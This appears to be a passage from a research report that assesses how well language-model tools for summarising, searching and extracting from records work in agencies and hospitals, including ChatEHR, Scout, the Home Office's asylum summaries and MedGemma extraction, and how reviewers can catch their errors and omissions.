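The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with it and without it (p = 0.37). Drafts written with it were longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, and half believed it saved them time.

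The tool would have looked much better if it had been compared only with past practice. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. But they also preferred the questions written during the trial by adjudicators without the tool, by 56% to 26%. Those adjudicators had no backlog, knew that researchers were watching, and may have been better than average. An agency that introduced the tool and compared this year's work with last year's could credit the tool with an improvement that had other causes.

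The tool may help weaker staff more. Two adjudicators said it often pointed them to topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with its help. But the group had only two people and was defined after the trial by their own answers, so the result is just a reason for another study.

### Chart search in hospitals

Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart from inside the hospital's record system. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that the system usually loads everything matching the document types and time range the user chooses, rather than searching the chart. If this exceeds the model's context window, the system splits the record and processes the parts in parallel. ChatEHR had more than 3,400 users by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*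 page.

Shah and colleagues estimated errors in 719 summaries from late 2025 using a checker adapted from VeriFact, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The checker found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the chart and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. Most of the errors that people reviewed from the earlier pilot involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done something, or the overall purpose of care.

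A model produced these counts, and a similar check at Duke University's hospitals suggests that they may be too high. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check the output of Scout, an agentic search tool that attaches a citation to every claim. People then reviewed five outputs containing 187 claims, of which GPT-4.1 had flagged 17 as unsupported. They found that the chart supported 11 of the 17, and that 2 more were true but lacked a proper citation. The other 4, about 2% of all claims, were real errors, mostly outdated information and symptoms in the wrong list. If 11 in 17 of Stanford's flags were also mistaken, its summaries would contain about 0.8 unsupported claims each, but this is only a guess because the two checks used different models.

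Duke also ran a randomised trial, which is the best evidence that such tools save time. Twenty clinical staff each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a case for a cancer meeting, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system. The average time fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0 with Scout, including the time participants spent checking its answers. Senior physicians who did not know which tool had been used scored the results out of 10. Scout's results were no worse on accuracy or relevance and 0.84 points better on completeness, though participants felt they had done slightly worse with it. The physicians who scored the work had also written the tasks, and each specialty had only two to six participants.

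Shah and colleagues estimated the value of Stanford's chat interface at $2.2 million a year. They assumed that each query saves 10 minutes, then multiplied by 300 queries a day and a physician's hourly pay. They also cautioned that saved minutes often come in fragments too short for other work. VentureBeat reported a claim by Stanford's chief information officer that emergency physicians spent 40% less time on chart review during handoffs, but gave no details of how anyone measured the reduction.

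A Stanford pilot tested software that drafted discharge summaries and linked every statement to a source note. According to the medical reference service epocrates, two thirds of physicians felt that the tool saved time, but the measured difference was not statistically significant, with median documentation time falling by up to 2.9 minutes for five of seven physicians. Users reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few invented statements, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*.

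Hospitals also rely on users to report errors, and few do. About 5% of ChatEHR's users rated its answers, and Scout's users rated 4.2% of its answers. Griot's *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* found that reports at a Belgian hospital became rarer once the assistant was in routine use. A drop in error reports is therefore poor evidence that a system has improved.

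### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. In the 2024 pilots covered by its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists checked the summaries before caseworkers received them and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information.

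Caseworkers with summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. They logged these times themselves. In a survey with 26 responses, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, 42% said it contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. Some said it saved little time because it did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple.

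A quality check of a sample of decisions found similar results with and without summaries. But specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, so the pilot did not test what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty one. Without that filter, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would reach caseworkers with errors or gaps.

The tool went into operation in April 2026. A member of Parliament had asked how the department would stop faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. In a written answer, *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions. He did not mention any check of each summary before use. If caseworkers read the whole transcript, the summary can save time only when they return to a case or look something up. The evaluation does not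 show whether the 23 minutes saved came from those uses or from caseworkers reading less.

The Home Office also piloted a search assistant for its country policy documents, a form of reference retrieval. Caseworkers saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and they reported that the answer and its references were sufficient for 82% of queries. These are users' judgements, and the evaluation did not check the answers against the policy documents.

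### Case-note search in US counties

Several American child welfare agencies use Augintel, commercial software that searches and summarises case notes. StateScoop's *Pennsylvania county taps natural language processing to help child welfare caseworkers* describes its introduction in Washington County, where each caseworker handles 23 to 28 cases at once. The county's director hoped it would help staff find relatives who could take in a child. The company says agencies in Illinois, Hawaii and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced their administrative burden by 20%.

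Augintel's chief executive, Marty Elisco, writes that Allegheny caseworkers estimate they save five hours a week. He also quotes a Hawaii caseworker who could tell a service provider over the phone whether a family had used its services before, without returning to the office. Officials there told him that staff write fuller notes now that colleagues can find them.

These benefits are plausible, and a caseworker who used to click through notes one by one probably saves time. But neither account gives any measure of accuracy. In the Hawaii example, if the search had missed the earlier referral, the caseworker would have told the provider "no" just as confidently.

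### Catching wrong values

Agencies usually answer concerns about errors by saying that a person checks the output. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *AI in Child Welfare* (2026), a US federal publication, recommends keeping a "human in the loop" and warns against relying too much on automated results, but does not say how many errors that person catches.

The most relevant experiment is in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors and a medical student at Mount Sinai each filled in a research database for 20 patients. For ten, they reviewed the chart by hand. For the other ten, they corrected values that MedGemma 3, an open model, had extracted by reading all the relevant notes in pieces. Clicking a value opened the source note with the passage highlighted.

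| | By hand | Correcting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Values that matched the reference | 142 of 207 (68%) | 185 of 207 (89%) |
| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

The gain was largest for fields that required information from several notes. A typical patient had 279 notes totaling about 400,000 characters, too much to read in 9.4 minutes. The manual reviewers must have searched and skimmed, so the experiment compares two ways of searching a chart. A single clinician wrote the reference answers, which matched the independent reviewers only 81% of the time when those reviewers agreed with each other, so some of the apparent errors in both columns are probably sound answers.

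Reviewers are much less accurate when a system gives them wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

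Reading a mammogram takes more judgement than comparing a value with a quoted sentence, so these losses are probably larger than those an extraction pipeline would cause. But reviewers of such a pipeline also see a long run of right answers before a wrong one.

Experience also mattered in a smaller test. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined 50 drafts written by a model. One described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the invented treatment and the least experienced left it in.

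Links to sources should make checking faster, and the Home Office's users, whose tool had none, wanted them. But the studies do not isolate the effect of links, because Neuse and colleagues' reviewers and Scout's users had them together with extracted values. Links also cannot show that an accurate quotation is misleading, as with the withdrawn report in the invented family file.

Checking can also take up much of the time that a tool saves. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. It also reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so checking can be worth the time. In Colorado, adjudicators edited most drafts and improved them, but on complex claims the editing took as much time as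 the tool had saved.

### Why missing values are harder to see

A reviewer can usually check a wrong value against a passage in the record, but a blank cell or a "not documented" gives no passage to open. To confirm that the information is missing, the reviewer has to repeat the search or read the file. A reviewer with 3.6 minutes per patient will mostly check the cells that are filled in.

Neuse and colleagues' study offers slight evidence of this. In a benchmark before the experiment, MedGemma never returned a value for three of the twelve fields, including family history of cancer. The types of cancer in a patient's family were later among the least accurate fields.

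Omissions are also common. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 chart summaries written by an early GPT-4. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. Some information was missing because the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, but some was in notes that the model had received. The count of 46 includes only omissions that the physicians noticed.

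Some omissions do not matter. In the emergency department study, the 50 drafts had six omissions, and physicians who wrote their own notes had left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases.

Automatic checkers also have trouble detecting missing facts, and the problem is clearer in their case. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed versions of accurate medical consultation notes by adding or altering facts, or by removing one fact. They measured how often a model acting as judge scored the flawed note below the original. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones, where guessing would give 0.50. Rewording the judges' instructions did not fix this.

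Detection improved when the researchers had a model list the facts in the transcript and check for each one in the note, instead of asking whether anything was missing, but two versions of this method still missed most omissions. One detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes, and the other detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

The evidence about people is more mixed. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors. That result may not hold for case files, because a physician can keep a whole consultation in mind but not a chart of 279 notes. Listing every fact first, as Fox and colleagues did with transcripts, would require reading the whole file, which the search step is meant to avoid.

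A more practical approach is to give reviewers a short list of possible omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) ranks facts from the record that a model's summary of a hospital stay may have left out. Two clinicians judged its top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as real omissions, but both confirmed only 2.8. They agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

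### Sampling the negatives

Agencies tend to check only what the system flags, which measures precision but leaves recall unknown. One of Stanford's automations screens 600 charts to find the 10 to 40 patients who may be eligible for hospice care. Clinicians' feedback on its suggestions was 81% positive, but doesn't cover the 560 or more patients it didn't flag. If 1% of them were eligible, the system would have missed about six people.

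Reading a random sample of the unflagged files fills this gap, and it works best for common findings. Suppose again that a system with a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 processes 10,000 files. If half of the files contain the finding, the system flags 4,400 and leaves 5,600 unflagged, of which 750 are misses. A random sample of 300 unflagged files would contain about 40 of these misses. The agency could then estimate that recall lies between about 0.81 and 0.89.

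If only 2% of files contain the finding, as in the earlier calculation, there are 30 misses, and a sample of 300 would probably contain one or none. If it contains none, the share of misses is probably below 1%, but that could still mean as many as 95 missed files and a recall as low as 0.64.

For rare findings, sampling where misses are likely is more efficient. The agency could run a broad keyword list over the unflagged files and read those that match, along with files with badly scanned documents that the pipeline excluded. Reading 500 matching files might, for example, recover 27 of the 30 missed cases. The agency would still need to read a smaller random sample of the remaining files, because the keyword list can also miss cases.

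The readers should work without seeing the system's answer, because wrong suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists. They also need enough time. Reading 300 files at 9.4 minutes each takes 47 hours, and at that speed Neuse and colleagues' manual reviewers matched the reference on only 68% of values. A reader who skims an unflagged file can miss the same passage that the search missed, and the agency would then count the file as a confirmed negative.
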